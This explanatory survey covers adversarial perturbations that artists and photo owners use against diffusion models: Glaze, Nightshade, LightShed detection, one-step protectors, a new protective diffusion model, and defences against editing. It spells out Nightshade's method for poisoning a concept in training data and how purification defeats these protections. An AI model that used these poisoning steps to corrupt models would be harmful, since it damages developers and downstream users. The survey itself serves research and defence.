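Computer scientist Ben Zhao and his lab at the University of Chicago released two free programs for artists, Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. An artist runs Glaze on her pictures so that a model fine-tuned on them will fail to copy her style. She runs Nightshade to corrupt what a large model learns about an ordinary word, such as "dog", if its developer trains on her pictures without permission. Glaze directly protects the artist who uses it, whereas Nightshade helps artists only if the prospect of a damaged model changes what developers do.

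According to *Poisoning the machine* in University of Chicago Magazine, the work began when the fantasy artist Kim Van Deun heard about the lab's earlier tool against face recognition and wrote to ask whether something similar could protect art.

### Glaze: a different style as the target

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) found that the earlier tool barely hindered imitation, even when its changes were easy to see. A face-recognition network keeps mainly the information that identifies a person, whereas a generator's encoder has to keep enough to rebuild the whole picture, including objects, positions and colours. A perturbation that pushes all of these at once uses most of the permitted distortion on features that don't need to change.

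Only the style needs to change, but nobody has a formula for style. Impressionism probably depends more on colour, for example, and cubism more on shape. Glaze gets around this with style transfer, in which a generative model redraws a picture in another style and keeps the subject and layout:

1. Choose a target style. Glaze averages the encoder's features over the artist's own works and over a few works in each candidate style. It keeps the candidates whose distance from the artist falls between the 50th and 75th percentiles and picks one at random. A style that is too close would make no visible difference to the imitations.
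2. Redraw each artwork in that style with Stable Diffusion.
3. Perturb the original artwork until its features resemble those of the redrawn version.

The last step solves this problem:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_T)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0) over δ

E is again the encoder, x_T is the redrawn picture, and LPIPS compares the protected picture with the original. The limit p applies to the whole picture, so it is not comparable with a per-pixel budget such as 8/255. If p is 0.05, a perturbation with an LPIPS of 0.04 has no penalty, and one with an LPIPS of 0.07 has a penalty of 0.02 times the weight α.

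This is close to the encoder objective in Mist. But Mist's target pattern is unrelated to the artwork, and a model trained on the protected images produces damaged pictures. Glaze's target has the same content as the artwork, so their latents differ mostly in style, and the model should learn to draw the artist's usual subjects in the wrong style.

Shan and colleagues give two reasons why a small shift in an image's features may be enough. First, any shift changes a generator's output, whereas a classifier's answer changes only when the features cross a boundary. Second, someone who wants a convincing copy has no use for a poor imitation, such as a realist portrait with some of Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes mixed in.

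### What artists thought of the imitations

Shan and colleagues relied mainly on artists' judgement, because whether a picture captures someone's style is subjective. They surveyed 1,156 artists, 151 of whom also took a longer follow-up survey. Four working artists supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces each, and the team added works by 195 historical artists from WikiArt. To simulate an unauthorised user, the team captioned each piece automatically, added the artist's name to the caption, fine-tuned an image generator for 3,000 steps and generated new pictures with it.

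Each rater saw four imitations next to four originals and rated how well the protection had worked. The table shows how many chose "successful" or "very successful" when the generator was Stable Diffusion 2.1. Genre shift is the share of imitations for which the image encoder CLIP did not rank the artist's real genre in its top three.

| Limit p | Raters who called the protection successful | Genre shift |
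|---|---|---|
| 0 (unprotected) | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% |

Changes of size 0.05 give nearly all the benefit, and 92% of artists said they would post work with changes that large. About a third would accept 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible. Many said that having their style stolen would be far worse. More than 80% already put watermarks on their pictures or post them at low resolution.

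The results also held up in harder conditions. When the artist and the unauthorised user had different encoders, over 90% of raters still called the protection successful. For scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained a model on pictures customers uploaded, the figure for the working artists was 92.5%. The figure fell to 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's training pictures carried the perturbation. That case matters because established artists already have years of unprotected work online, though over 40% of surveyed artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total each year.

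The 93% success rate also includes imitations that raters judged to be bad pictures, so it doesn't measure how many imitations took on the target style. The raters came from a community that already feared imitation, and 97% of the artists surveyed expected imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Still, hardly any raters called the protection successful when none had been applied, so they were not approving everything they saw.

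The CLIP figures deserve more caution. WebGlaze, the browser version of Glaze, at first used a CLIP-based score to check whether each picture had enough protection. The University of Chicago team later dropped the score after finding that it detected the new style well but did not measure how much of the original style remained, which for some artists was still visible.

The University of Chicago team also warns on its website that Glaze does little or nothing for styles the base model has already learned, such as Van Gogh's or that of a popular anime game. The 2023 results suggested broader protection, since Glaze scored almost as well for historical artists as for living ones. The team does not claim that Glaze's protection is permanent. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that off-the-shelf techniques such as upscaling can get around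 it, and the team responded with a stronger version, 2.1.

### Nightshade: poisoning one word

A few artists can affect a model trained on five billion images because it learns each concept, such as "dog", mostly from pictures whose captions mention it. Any one concept appears in only a small part of the training set, which Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem*, calls concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a large public collection of captioned images, many concepts have few pictures each. To change what a model draws for one of these concepts, the poisoned pictures only have to compete with the clean pictures of that concept.

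The crude way to do this is to post pictures of cats with the caption "dog". When Shan tried it on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger version of Stable Diffusion, 500 such pictures had no clear effect and 1,000 did. A developer can catch them easily, though, because the captions don't match the pictures. Nightshade keeps the caption true and changes the features instead:

1. Choose the concept to corrupt, such as "dog", and an unrelated destination, such as "cat".
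2. Prompt an unpoisoned SDXL for "a photo of cat" several times. The results are the target images.
3. Take real photographs of dogs and perturb each one until its features resemble those of a target image. Examples in Shan's dissertation have an LPIPS limit of 0.07.
4. Publish the results with captions that correctly mention a dog.

Nightshade alters an image in much the same way as Glaze, but its target is a generated picture of a different thing instead of the same picture in another style. For example, a person looking at the altered image sees a dog, but the encoder passes the denoiser a representation closer to that of a cat.

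Each poisoned picture also affects the model more than an ordinary one. Clean photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, background and caption, so their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out, whereas poisoned pictures all shift the weights towards the same target. *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training* (Januseva and Zarina, 2025) reports that as few as 50 poisoned pictures can be enough, compared with the 1,000 that the crude method needed.

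Shan tested Nightshade on a latent diffusion model trained from scratch and on three existing models that continued training on poisoned data: Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. Attention maps showed that, after poisoning, a model associated the word "hat" with a banana and "handbag" with a fork.

The damage also spread to words that nobody had targeted. After training on 200 poisoned pictures of dogs, SDXL drew related concepts wrongly too. Januseva and Zarina give "puppy", "husky" and "wolf" as examples of words that poisoning "dog" can affect. This is probably because related words have similar vectors in the model, so changing one also affects the others. Poisoning "fantasy art" likewise spoiled related prompts and had little effect on unrelated ones. Attacks on "dog" and "fantasy art" both worked in the same model, and as the number of poisoned concepts grew, even unrelated prompts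 produced badly damaged pictures. According to University of Chicago Magazine, Zhao told an audience that a model with 500 poisoned prompts can produce only random pixels.

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned pictures into the training data themselves, so the results do not show that artists' uploads have damaged a commercial generator. That would require enough poisoned pictures of the same concept to enter one company's training set, get past its filters and outweigh its clean pictures of that concept. Outsiders can't easily check these conditions, because many companies do not disclose their training data. The evidence for Glaze is slightly stronger because scenario.gg was a working service with an unknown model, but the researchers uploaded those pictures themselves too.

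### A test on one illustrator's drawings

Januseva and Zarina tested Glaze, Nightshade and Mist on 20 unpublished digital portraits by Januseva. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on the unprotected drawings and on seven protected versions. They then asked 71 people, 45 of them artists, how closely the generated pictures resembled the originals, and whether they would accept each tool's visible changes in exchange for its protection.

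| Protection | Similarity to the originals | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| Glaze, default | 51% | 38% |
| Glaze, high | 28% | 61% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 45% |
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 43% | 48% |
| Mist, low | 33% | 76% |
| Mist, default | 17% | 79% |
| Mist, high | 9% | 49% |

At its default setting, Glaze made little difference. Most people who rejected it said it protected too weakly, and hardly anyone minded how it looked. The scoring favoured Mist somewhat, because texture and image quality made up half the score and Mist is designed to ruin both. But Mist also did much better on facial features and colours, where default Glaze lowered the scores by only 4 and 8 percentage points.

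These figures are far from the 93% in the Glaze team's own tests, probably in part because the drawings are clean digital illustrations. Januseva and Zarina note that Glaze works better on painterly styles. Their results come from a single artist, and even the unprotected model imitated the style only moderately well. For an illustrator with a similar style, though, these results are a better guide than an average over Monet and Van Gogh.

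Nightshade made the imitation slightly worse but did not make the model confuse one concept with another. This is unsurprising because teaching a model a style from 20 portraits is very different from teaching a large model a common word.

### Patterns that a detector can find

Nightshade works only if developers don't notice the poisoned pictures. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists not to label them as poisoned, since developers would then filter them out. The university's team says Glaze's changes are hard to locate because they differ in every artwork. In an early test that supported this, Shan and colleagues gave a general-purpose outlier detector 20 clean works by an artist and used it to pick out protected ones. It found fewer than 53% of the protected works, and more than a third of the pictures it flagged were clean.

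Purpose-built detectors do better. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, December 2025) examines how one of them, LightShed, responds to both tools. Other researchers had trained this network to reconstruct a perturbation and subtract it from the picture. Martin and colleagues made four versions of each of nine artworks: clean, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze.

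LightShed's internal representations of the versions grouped mainly by artwork, so the perturbations had not made the pictures look like something else. Within each group, clean and Nightshade versions formed separate clusters. Versions treated with both tools overlapped with the Glaze versions because the last tool applied left the strongest trace. The network detected the perturbations mostly in its second and third layers, through a few features that responded similarly across pictures and styles.

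Martin and colleagues also broke down 42 other pictures into waves of different widths and directions. Glaze and Nightshade concentrated the energy of their changes along the directions that were already strongest in the picture, whereas random noise would have spread its energy across all the waves. This helps explain why people barely notice the changes.

The team is therefore right that the perturbation depends on the artwork, but the perturbations still have enough in common for a trained network to recognise them. Using Glaze and Nightshade together made detection easier. This evidence is limited to nine artworks and one detector, LightShed, which was designed specifically for this kind of perturbation. However, a company that wanted to screen its training data could also build such a detector.

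If a developer detects a picture treated with Nightshade and throws it away, the picture can't poison the model, but the model also doesn't train on the artist's work, which may be all she wanted. She gains nothing if the developer instead removes the poison and keeps the picture.

### Versions, uptake and cost

The University of Chicago's *Glaze* page offers version 2.2 for Windows, which supports Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards. Nightshade has changed less. The university's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page lists version 1.0 for Windows and version 1.0.2, an April 2024 bug fix, for Macs.

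Artists adopted both tools quickly. Shan and colleagues counted more than 740,000 downloads of Glaze by June 2023, and University of Chicago Magazine later put the total at almost seven million. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, according to Artnet News. By June 2025, the two tools had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge (2025). But downloads are weak evidence of regular use. Of the 45 artists in Januseva and Zarina's survey, four used Glaze, two used Nightshade, and four were on Cara, an art-sharing site with Glaze built in.

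Processing time depends heavily on the computer. Shan and colleagues reported an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Januseva and Zarina, who had no powerful graphics card, waited two to three hours per drawing for Glaze and about an hour for Nightshade. According to the Nightshade guide, a 20-minute job can take five hours if other large programs are using the computer's memory. WebGlaze avoids the problem by processing pictures on a university machine, and it deletes them afterwards. It is free, but artists need an invitation, and the team does not invite people who make art with AI.

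Both tools also leave visible artefacts, mostly on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Artists can lower the intensity, but this weakens the effect. Nightshade alone is not meant to protect a style, so the team recommends that artists at risk of imitation apply Nightshade first and then Glaze, although this may make the artefacts worse.

Nightshade also needs a single word for the main subject of each picture. The program suggests one, which the artist can correct. The artist should then use the word in the caption or nearby text so that a model connects it with the picture.

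### Harm to people who have permission

DailyAI reports that some critics have likened Nightshade to a cyberattack on AI models. A poisoned model gives wrong pictures to everyone who uses it, including people who have never copied an artist. The damage also spreads between related words, so it can spoil what the model learned from pictures used with their owners' permission. A developer who licenses some pictures and scrapes others would lose part of the value of the licensed ones.

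The team replies that it wants to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that paying artists for a licence becomes a realistic alternative, and that it does not want to break models. Zhao told Document Journal (2023) that requests not to train on a picture depend on companies' good behaviour, which nobody can verify, and that security often works by making one option more costly so that people choose another. On the university's podcast Big Brains, he described Nightshade as giving copyright "a little bit of teeth".

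This answers the objection for developers, who can avoid poisoned images by training only on pictures they have licensed. An artist who grants a licence can also supply the clean originals. It is a weaker answer for a small research group that relies on images scraped by others, or for the public, who have no say in what a company trains on.

The argument also depends on how much Nightshade adds to a developer's costs. If poisoned images are hard to detect, every scraped image is a risk. If a detector can remove them cheaply, a large company pays for the detector once and keeps scraping, while smaller developers who can't afford one suffer most of the damage.

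## Generating the perturbation with a diffusion model

Projected gradient descent starts from scratch for every picture, which makes it too slow for many people who might want it. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) timed six such methods on 512 × 512 pictures. On an Apple M1 Max, PhotoGuard took about six minutes per picture and Anti-DreamBooth about two hours. An owner with 100 photographs would wait ten hours for PhotoGuard and more than eight days for Anti-DreamBooth. A data-centre graphics card cut the time per picture to 7 seconds for PhotoGuard and just under four minutes for Anti-DreamBooth, but few owners have one.

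Taking fewer steps helps only up to a point. *RAPID* (2026) looks at text-to-image services whose providers want to stop others from training a copy on their output. Even a method with a single gradient step added 4.5 seconds per picture and needed 33 gigabytes of memory. The alternative is to do the slow computation once, in training, and reuse the result for every new picture.

### Networks that protect a picture in one step

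Guo, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting your portraits*, trained a network called RID on 70,000 photographs of faces. RID takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation, and its last layer keeps every value within the budget. It is trained to produce perturbations that raise Stable Diffusion's denoising loss, using Xue and colleagues' shortcut of leaving the denoiser's contribution out of the gradient. With this loss alone, RID left faint grid patterns on the photographs. Guo and colleagues therefore computed Anti-DreamBooth perturbations for 7,000 of the photographs and added a penalty for differences between these and RID's output. A network trained only to copy the Anti-DreamBooth perturbations gave too little protection.

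RID takes 0.12 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card and 1.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. Guo and colleagues say this is 4,400 times faster than the leading methods, based on tests in which AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth took more than 500 seconds. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* reports 35 and 225 seconds for the same two methods on the same type of card. By those figures, RID would be about 300 to 1,900 times faster.

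FastProtect, the method introduced in that paper, stores perturbations instead of training a network to produce them. The simplest version adds the same perturbation to every picture, but this protects less well than optimising a perturbation for each picture. FastProtect therefore sorts pictures into four groups by their latents and stores a perturbation for each group. The full version also has three target patterns, from sparse to dense, and picks the one that best suits the picture's texture. In the table, a higher FID means stronger protection.

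| Perturbation | FID |
|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, optimised for each picture | 227.6 |
| One stored perturbation for all pictures | 207.6 |
| Average of four stored perturbations | 214.5 |
| Stored perturbation for the picture's group | 225.9 |
| Full FastProtect | 238.8 |

The full version takes 0.04 seconds on a graphics card and 2.9 seconds on a processor. But the protection became significantly stronger when the researchers refined its perturbations with 25 rounds of projected gradient descent.

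One-step networks can also learn to produce perturbations that withstand compression. *GAP-Diff* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) trained its network on photographs that had gone through simulated JPEG compression or blurring. After real JPEG compression, a model personalised on the protected photographs produced no detectable face in 78% of its pictures, compared with 32% for MetaCloak, the best of the older methods. Random noise, which was not part of the training, did much more damage. Adding it to the protected photographs cut the share of pictures with no detectable face from 95% to 26%.

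All these methods produce a perturbation in a single pass, whereas an optimiser can revise its perturbation a hundred times. Like an optimiser, a diffusion model works in many steps, but it doesn't have to run the surrogate at any of them.

### A diffusion process over perturbations

In November 2026, Jiwon Park, Jihye Kang and Namhyuk Ahn presented the protective diffusion model in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. Ahn had also worked on FastProtect. The model turns noise into a perturbation for a particular photograph instead of into a picture. At each of 50 steps, a U-Net receives the unfinished perturbation and the clean photograph, then removes some of the noise. The network has 36 million weights, about a tenth as many as RID.

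Park and colleagues believe this is the first protection to sample its perturbation from a diffusion model, but there are close precedents for other purposes. *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion model on pairs of clean and altered pictures to produce new pictures that fool a classifier. *DiffProtect* (2023) uses a diffusion model to make faces that face-recognition systems misidentify. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers a diffusion model as it redraws a photograph, so that chatbots that can read images draw the wrong conclusions from it.

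### The target residual projection loss

Park and colleagues also designed a new loss, and much of the method's strength comes from it. It acts on the denoising residual r, the error in the denoiser's noise prediction, whose squared length is the user's training loss:

r = ε_θ(zₜ, t) − ε

gradient of ‖r‖² with respect to the weights = 2 · Jᵀr

The Jacobian, J, measures how the prediction changes with each weight the user trains. It differs between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the owner cannot know which the user will choose. At the start of fine-tuning, r is the same for both, so the owner can work on r without guessing the method.

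She also needs a direction in which to push r. ACE's designers had argued that a shared target makes the model learn the same bias from every photograph. Park and colleagues follow this reasoning, but they use the denoising residual of a target picture, r_t, where ACE uses the picture's latent. They compute r_t once, average it over timesteps and draws of noise, and use it for every photograph. The loss is

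L = −⟨r, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

where ⟨r, r_t⟩ is the dot product. Lowering L makes r longer in the direction of r_t and ignores its other components.

The more obvious choice would be to minimise the squared distance between r and r_t, but this can penalise a better perturbation. For example, if the target is (1, 0) and a better perturbation moves the residual from (2, 1) to (3, 0), the squared distance rises from 2 to 4.

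| Residual | Projection onto the target | Squared distance to the target | User's training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The move takes the residual further in the target direction and raises the user's training loss, so the owner should want it. A squared-error loss would penalise it, because the residual has overshot the target. Expanding the square shows why:

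‖r − r_t‖² = ‖r‖² − 2⟨r, r_t⟩ + ‖r_t‖²

The first term is the user's own training loss. An owner who minimises the whole expression is partly doing the user's work.

Park and colleagues tested both versions with projected gradient descent. The identity score in the next table is the similarity between generated and real faces, multiplied by the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds a face. A lower score is better for the owner. Unprotected photographs scored 0.406.

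| Budget | Squared distance | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.434 | 0.405 |
| 4/255 | 0.464 | 0.338 |
| 8/255 | 0.457 | 0.134 |
| 12/255 | 0.360 | 0.069 |
| 16/255 | 0.316 | 0.035 |

At perturbation budgets up to 8/255, minimising the squared distance was worse than leaving the photographs unchanged. A long residual isn't enough either. Raising the training loss in no particular direction, as AdvDM does, produced the longest residuals but a score of only 0.346 at 12/255. Projecting onto ACE's target instead of r_t gave a score of 0.247.

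The owner computes r on the original weights, which change as soon as fine-tuning begins, so Park and colleagues measured the residual again on the fine-tuned model. It was still partly aligned with r_t, with a cosine of 0.37 for faces, compared with zero for unprotected photographs. The choice of target mattered a great deal for Mist, but Park and colleagues used the same target picture throughout, so it is unclear how much their result depends on that picture.

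### Imitation, then reward

Park and colleagues created training examples for the diffusion model by running projected gradient descent with the new loss on 5,000 faces and 5,000 artworks. They varied the step size and the number of rounds at random, because with fixed settings each picture would have had nearly only one correct perturbation, leaving the model no distribution to learn.

Imitation alone left the model well short of the optimiser, so they trained it further with the projection loss as a reward:

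1. Run the 50-step sampler on a photograph.
2. Pick two of the steps at random and have the network estimate the finished perturbation at each.
3. Bring each estimate within the budget and add it to the photograph.
4. Apply JPEG compression, resizing or random noise to the result, or leave it unchanged, again at random.
5. Compute the projection loss on the surrogate and adjust the network to lower it.

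The method computes gradients through only two of the 50 steps, because using all of them would take more memory than a graphics card has. It never picks those two from the first 30% of the steps, where the perturbation is still mostly noise.

Both stages are necessary. In a test on ten people, the similarity between generated and real faces was 0.118 with the full training, 0.171 with imitation alone and 0.175 with the reward alone.

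Training took about 34 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. The trained model takes about one second per picture, compared with 10.4 seconds for the optimiser it imitates, so the time saved matches the training time after roughly 13,000 pictures. Most people's albums hold far fewer, but any number of owners can use the same trained model.

### Comparison with nine other methods

For the main test, Park and colleagues used four photographs of each of 20 celebrities and four works by each of 20 artists. They protected every picture at a budget of 12/255. All the methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate except RID, which was used as released. They then personalised the same version of Stable Diffusion with LoRA. The style score is the similarity between the generated pictures and the artist's own, and lower is again better for the owner. A lower LPIPS means a less visible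 perturbation.

| Method | Seconds per picture | LPIPS, faces | Identity score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | – | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.254 |
| Mist | 11.3 | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.263 |
| SDS, lowering the loss | 5.5 | 0.174 | 0.498 | 0.293 |
| AdvDM | 11.1 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| ACE | 33.6 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.329 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
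| CAAT | 29.9 | 0.221 | 0.346 | 0.351 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 | 0.240 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| RID | 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.362 | 0.374 |
| Protective diffusion model | 1.0 | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.156 |
| The same, weakened | 1.0 | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.207 |

The protective diffusion model has the best scores by a wide margin, though at full strength its perturbations are the most visible on faces. The weakened version's perturbations are less visible than those of every other method except SDS, and it still protects far better than any of them. Even at full strength, a detector found a face in about 61% of the generated pictures, but those faces looked little like the real person.

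One baseline, the variant of SDS that lowers the training loss, did worse than no protection on faces, with an identity score of 0.498 against 0.443 for unprotected photographs. Lowering the loss may have made the faces easier to learn. The method did reduce the style score for artworks, so it might help artists, but it is a poor choice for protecting photographs of faces.

MetaCloak and Anti-DreamBooth may have scored poorly partly because the evaluation used LoRA, while both were designed with DreamBooth in mind. In Ye and colleagues' DreamBooth comparison, MetaCloak had the highest FID for faces at 16/255. RID is at a disadvantage on artworks because its training set contained only faces.

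The new loss seems to account for most of the improvement over RID. When Park and colleagues trained the same U-Net to produce its perturbation in one pass, the similarity between generated and real faces was 0.138, not much worse than the 0.118 with 50 steps. RID scored 0.380 in the main test. The extra steps mattered more for artworks, where the style score was 0.228 with one pass and 0.145 with 50 steps. Running the finished model for only five steps takes 0.16 seconds and still protects images better than all nine baselines.

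### After purification and on other models

Park and colleagues also processed the protected photographs before fine-tuning, as an unauthorised user might. The table gives identity scores for ten of the celebrities. WebP is a compression format that was not used in the model's training. Noisy upscaling adds random noise and then runs a diffusion model built to enlarge pictures. In the last row, the image generator FLUX lightly redraws each photograph, with an instruction to remove noise.

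| Processing | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | Protective diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| Halving the size and restoring it | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.176 |
| WebP, quality 75 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| FLUX | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

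PhotoGuard loses its protection after JPEG compression, while the protective diffusion model keeps most of its protection. Much of this robustness comes from the random processing in the reward stage, since a version trained without it scored 0.209 after JPEG compression. However, no method offers meaningful protection against the two generative tools.

Park and colleagues suggest adding such tools to the reward, which would slow down training but not the protection of each picture. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...* with UnGANable, an older protection that optimises each image separately. After every round of optimisation, they ran the protected image through a diffusion model that removes perturbations, so that the next round could adapt. This seemed to destabilise the optimisation. A network that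 learns from thousands of pictures may cope better, but nobody has shown that it does.

How well the protection transfers depends on how much the user's model differs from the surrogate. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the identity score was 0.076, almost as low as on the surrogate. On SDXL, which has a different encoder and a larger denoiser, it rose to 0.461. That is still below the 0.662 for unprotected photographs, and the five other methods in this test gave no protection on SDXL. But a user who switches to SDXL still gets a better likeness from protected photographs than Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced from unprotected ones, which scored 0.406.

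The experiments did not test generators with transformer denoisers, such as Stable Diffusion 3, or personalisation with full DreamBooth. The baselines did not include FastProtect or GAP-Diff, so RID is the only other trained protector in the comparison. The user also had only protected pictures to train on, although most people already have unprotected photographs online.

The test also did not cover tools that copy a face from a single photograph without fine-tuning. The projection loss is based on the fine-tuning gradient, which these tools never compute. *IDProtector* (2024) trains a one-step network to make the face such a tool generates differ as much as possible from the one it would generate from the clean photograph. An owner worried about both kinds of misuse would need a protection that combines the two aims, as Jia and colleagues attempted with their two perturbations.

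## Perturbations that disrupt image editing

Editing involves no training, so the owner of a photograph doesn't have to allow for changes in the model's weights. But editing needs only one photograph, so each must have enough protection by itself, whereas twenty protected photographs in a fine-tuning set can combine to degrade the model. The owner also doesn't know what instruction the user will type, which part of the picture they will keep or how many times they will try. If a result is poor, the user can change the random seed and run the editor again within seconds.

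### PhotoGuard

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard in two versions. The version that needs less compute moves the photograph's latent towards that of a plain grey image, using the encoder objective that Mist later adopted. Salman and colleagues ran it for 200 rounds at 16/255 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one example, the user takes a photograph of two men watching tennis, keeps their heads and asks for a wedding. When the photograph is protected, the result still shows two men in wedding suits, though with visible signs of manipulation. The perturbation corrupts the latent but leaves the prompt unchanged, so the prompt can still guide the denoiser.

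The costly version acts on the finished edit:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − y‖² over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ b for every pixel value i

Here f is the whole editing process, including the prompt, and y is a target picture such as plain grey. Backpropagating the gradient through every denoising step took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so Salman and colleagues used only a few steps. With this version, the wedding suits disappeared too.

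The researchers made 60 edits of protected pictures and compared them with edits of the clean pictures that used the same random seed. The PSNR between the two was 14.9 dB for the version that needs less computation and 13.6 dB for the one that needs more. Random noise of the same strength gave 19.2 dB, so even noise that isn't designed to disrupt editing changes the result somewhat. A low PSNR doesn't prove that the edit failed, because two quite different edits can both be convincing.

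The slower version loses its advantage when the owner can't predict the user's instruction. *SPIN* compares the two versions on an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, where the faster one took 8.4 seconds per picture and the slower one took 311. When the user typed the same instruction the owner had used in the optimisation, 58% of edits failed with the faster version and 66% with the slower one. With five other instructions, 67% failed with the faster version and 64% with the slower one.

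Salman and colleagues expected cropping, filters and newer models to weaken PhotoGuard. They proposed that the companies developing editors should offer the protection themselves and train each new model to produce bad edits of pictures that already carry it. This would solve the problem of future models only for developers who took part, and a user could still choose another company's editor.

### Unknown masks

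When a user draws a mask to keep part of a picture, such as a face, perturbations outside that part have no effect because the editor never receives those pixels. The picture's owner can guess that a user will keep her face, but she can't guess the exact outline of the mask.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, designed a protection for this case. They noticed that ordinary diffusion models start with coarse outlines and add detail later, whereas models trained to fill in masked regions reproduce the details of a face at the very first denoising step. This is probably because their training rewards them for copying the region that the mask leaves visible. DiffusionGuard therefore acts on the first step alone:

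maximise ‖ε_θ(x_T, T, M, x + δ)‖² over δ, with the usual budget

Here x_T is pure noise, T is the highest timestep and M is the mask. The loss makes the predicted noise as large as possible, without using a target picture or comparing the prediction with the true noise. Each round needs only one run of the denoiser. For each round, the program makes a new mask by tracing the outline of the owner's mask, moving the points on it inwards by random amounts and filling in the new shape.

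Choi and colleagues tested 42 pictures, each with five masks and ten prompts, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The score in the table measures how well the change in the picture matches the change described in the prompt, so a lower score means stronger protection.

| Protection | Mask used in the optimisation | Four other masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.2 | 23.3 |
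| DiffusionGuard | 19.0 | 21.8 |
| Mist | – | 23.9 |
| AdvDM | – | 24.3 |

PhotoGuard lost more than two-thirds of its effect when the mask changed. DiffusionGuard lost a little over half, so varying the mask helps, but the protection still depends on the outline. Mist and AdvDM, which spread their changes over the whole picture, hardly worked. Judged by the PSNR between clean and protected edits, DiffusionGuard did as well in 11 seconds as PhotoGuard did in 90, and as well at a perturbation budget of 6/255 as PhotoGuard did at 16/255.

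### Unknown instructions

With editors that follow written instructions, the user might not draw a mask. EditShield (2024) is an encoder method for these editors. According to *DCT-Shield* (2025), it pushes the protected picture's latent as far as possible from the original's, instead of towards a grey image. This objective doesn't involve the instruction, so the owner doesn't have to guess what it will be. The objective also doesn't account for what the denoiser does next. In *SPIN*'s comparison, EditShield made 60% of edits fail on the Stable Diffusion 3 editor with the original instructions and 50% with new ones.

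*SPIN* optimises for the finished edit, like the compute-heavy PhotoGuard, but avoids most of the computation. It runs the editor for the first few steps, then branches into four random continuations and predicts the final latent of each in a single step. The perturbation pushes these four predictions away from the latent of a normal edit. Because the continuations differ, the perturbation depends less on any one path through the denoising steps.

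The tests used 500 pictures at a perturbation budget of 8/255, each with its original editing instruction and five unrelated ones. An edit counted as failed only if two vision-language models, which can judge pictures as well as text, both judged it a failure.

| Protection | Stable Diffusion 3, original instruction | Stable Diffusion 3, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, original instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions |
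|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditShield | 60% | 50% | 77% | 79% |
| Mist | 56% | 66% | 86% | 83% |
| AdvDM | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| SPIN | 90% | 85% | 94% | 91% |

AdvDM performed almost as well as SPIN on Stable Diffusion 3 until the instruction changed. The percentages include edits that would have failed without protection, so the differences between methods are more informative than the percentages themselves. SPIN takes 16 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card.

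An owner with hundreds of pictures may prefer a method that doesn't search for a new perturbation for each one. DiffVax, published in 2026, trains a network to produce the perturbation in one forward pass, as RID does for fine-tuning. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) explain in *VETO* that the network learns by passing its protected pictures through a diffusion editor. They left DiffVax out of their own comparison because every new editor would require another compute-intensive training run. The owner saves time on each picture, but whoever supplies the network has to retrain it for each new editor.

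Some editing methods first run the denoising steps backwards, without randomness, to find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. They then denoise it with a new prompt. According to *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025), PhotoGuard and AdvDM are weaker against these methods because their objectives do not account for this chain of steps. One version of DIA maximises the distance between the photograph's latent and the noise at the end of the chain, so that small errors accumulate. It computes the gradient one step at a time to save memory.

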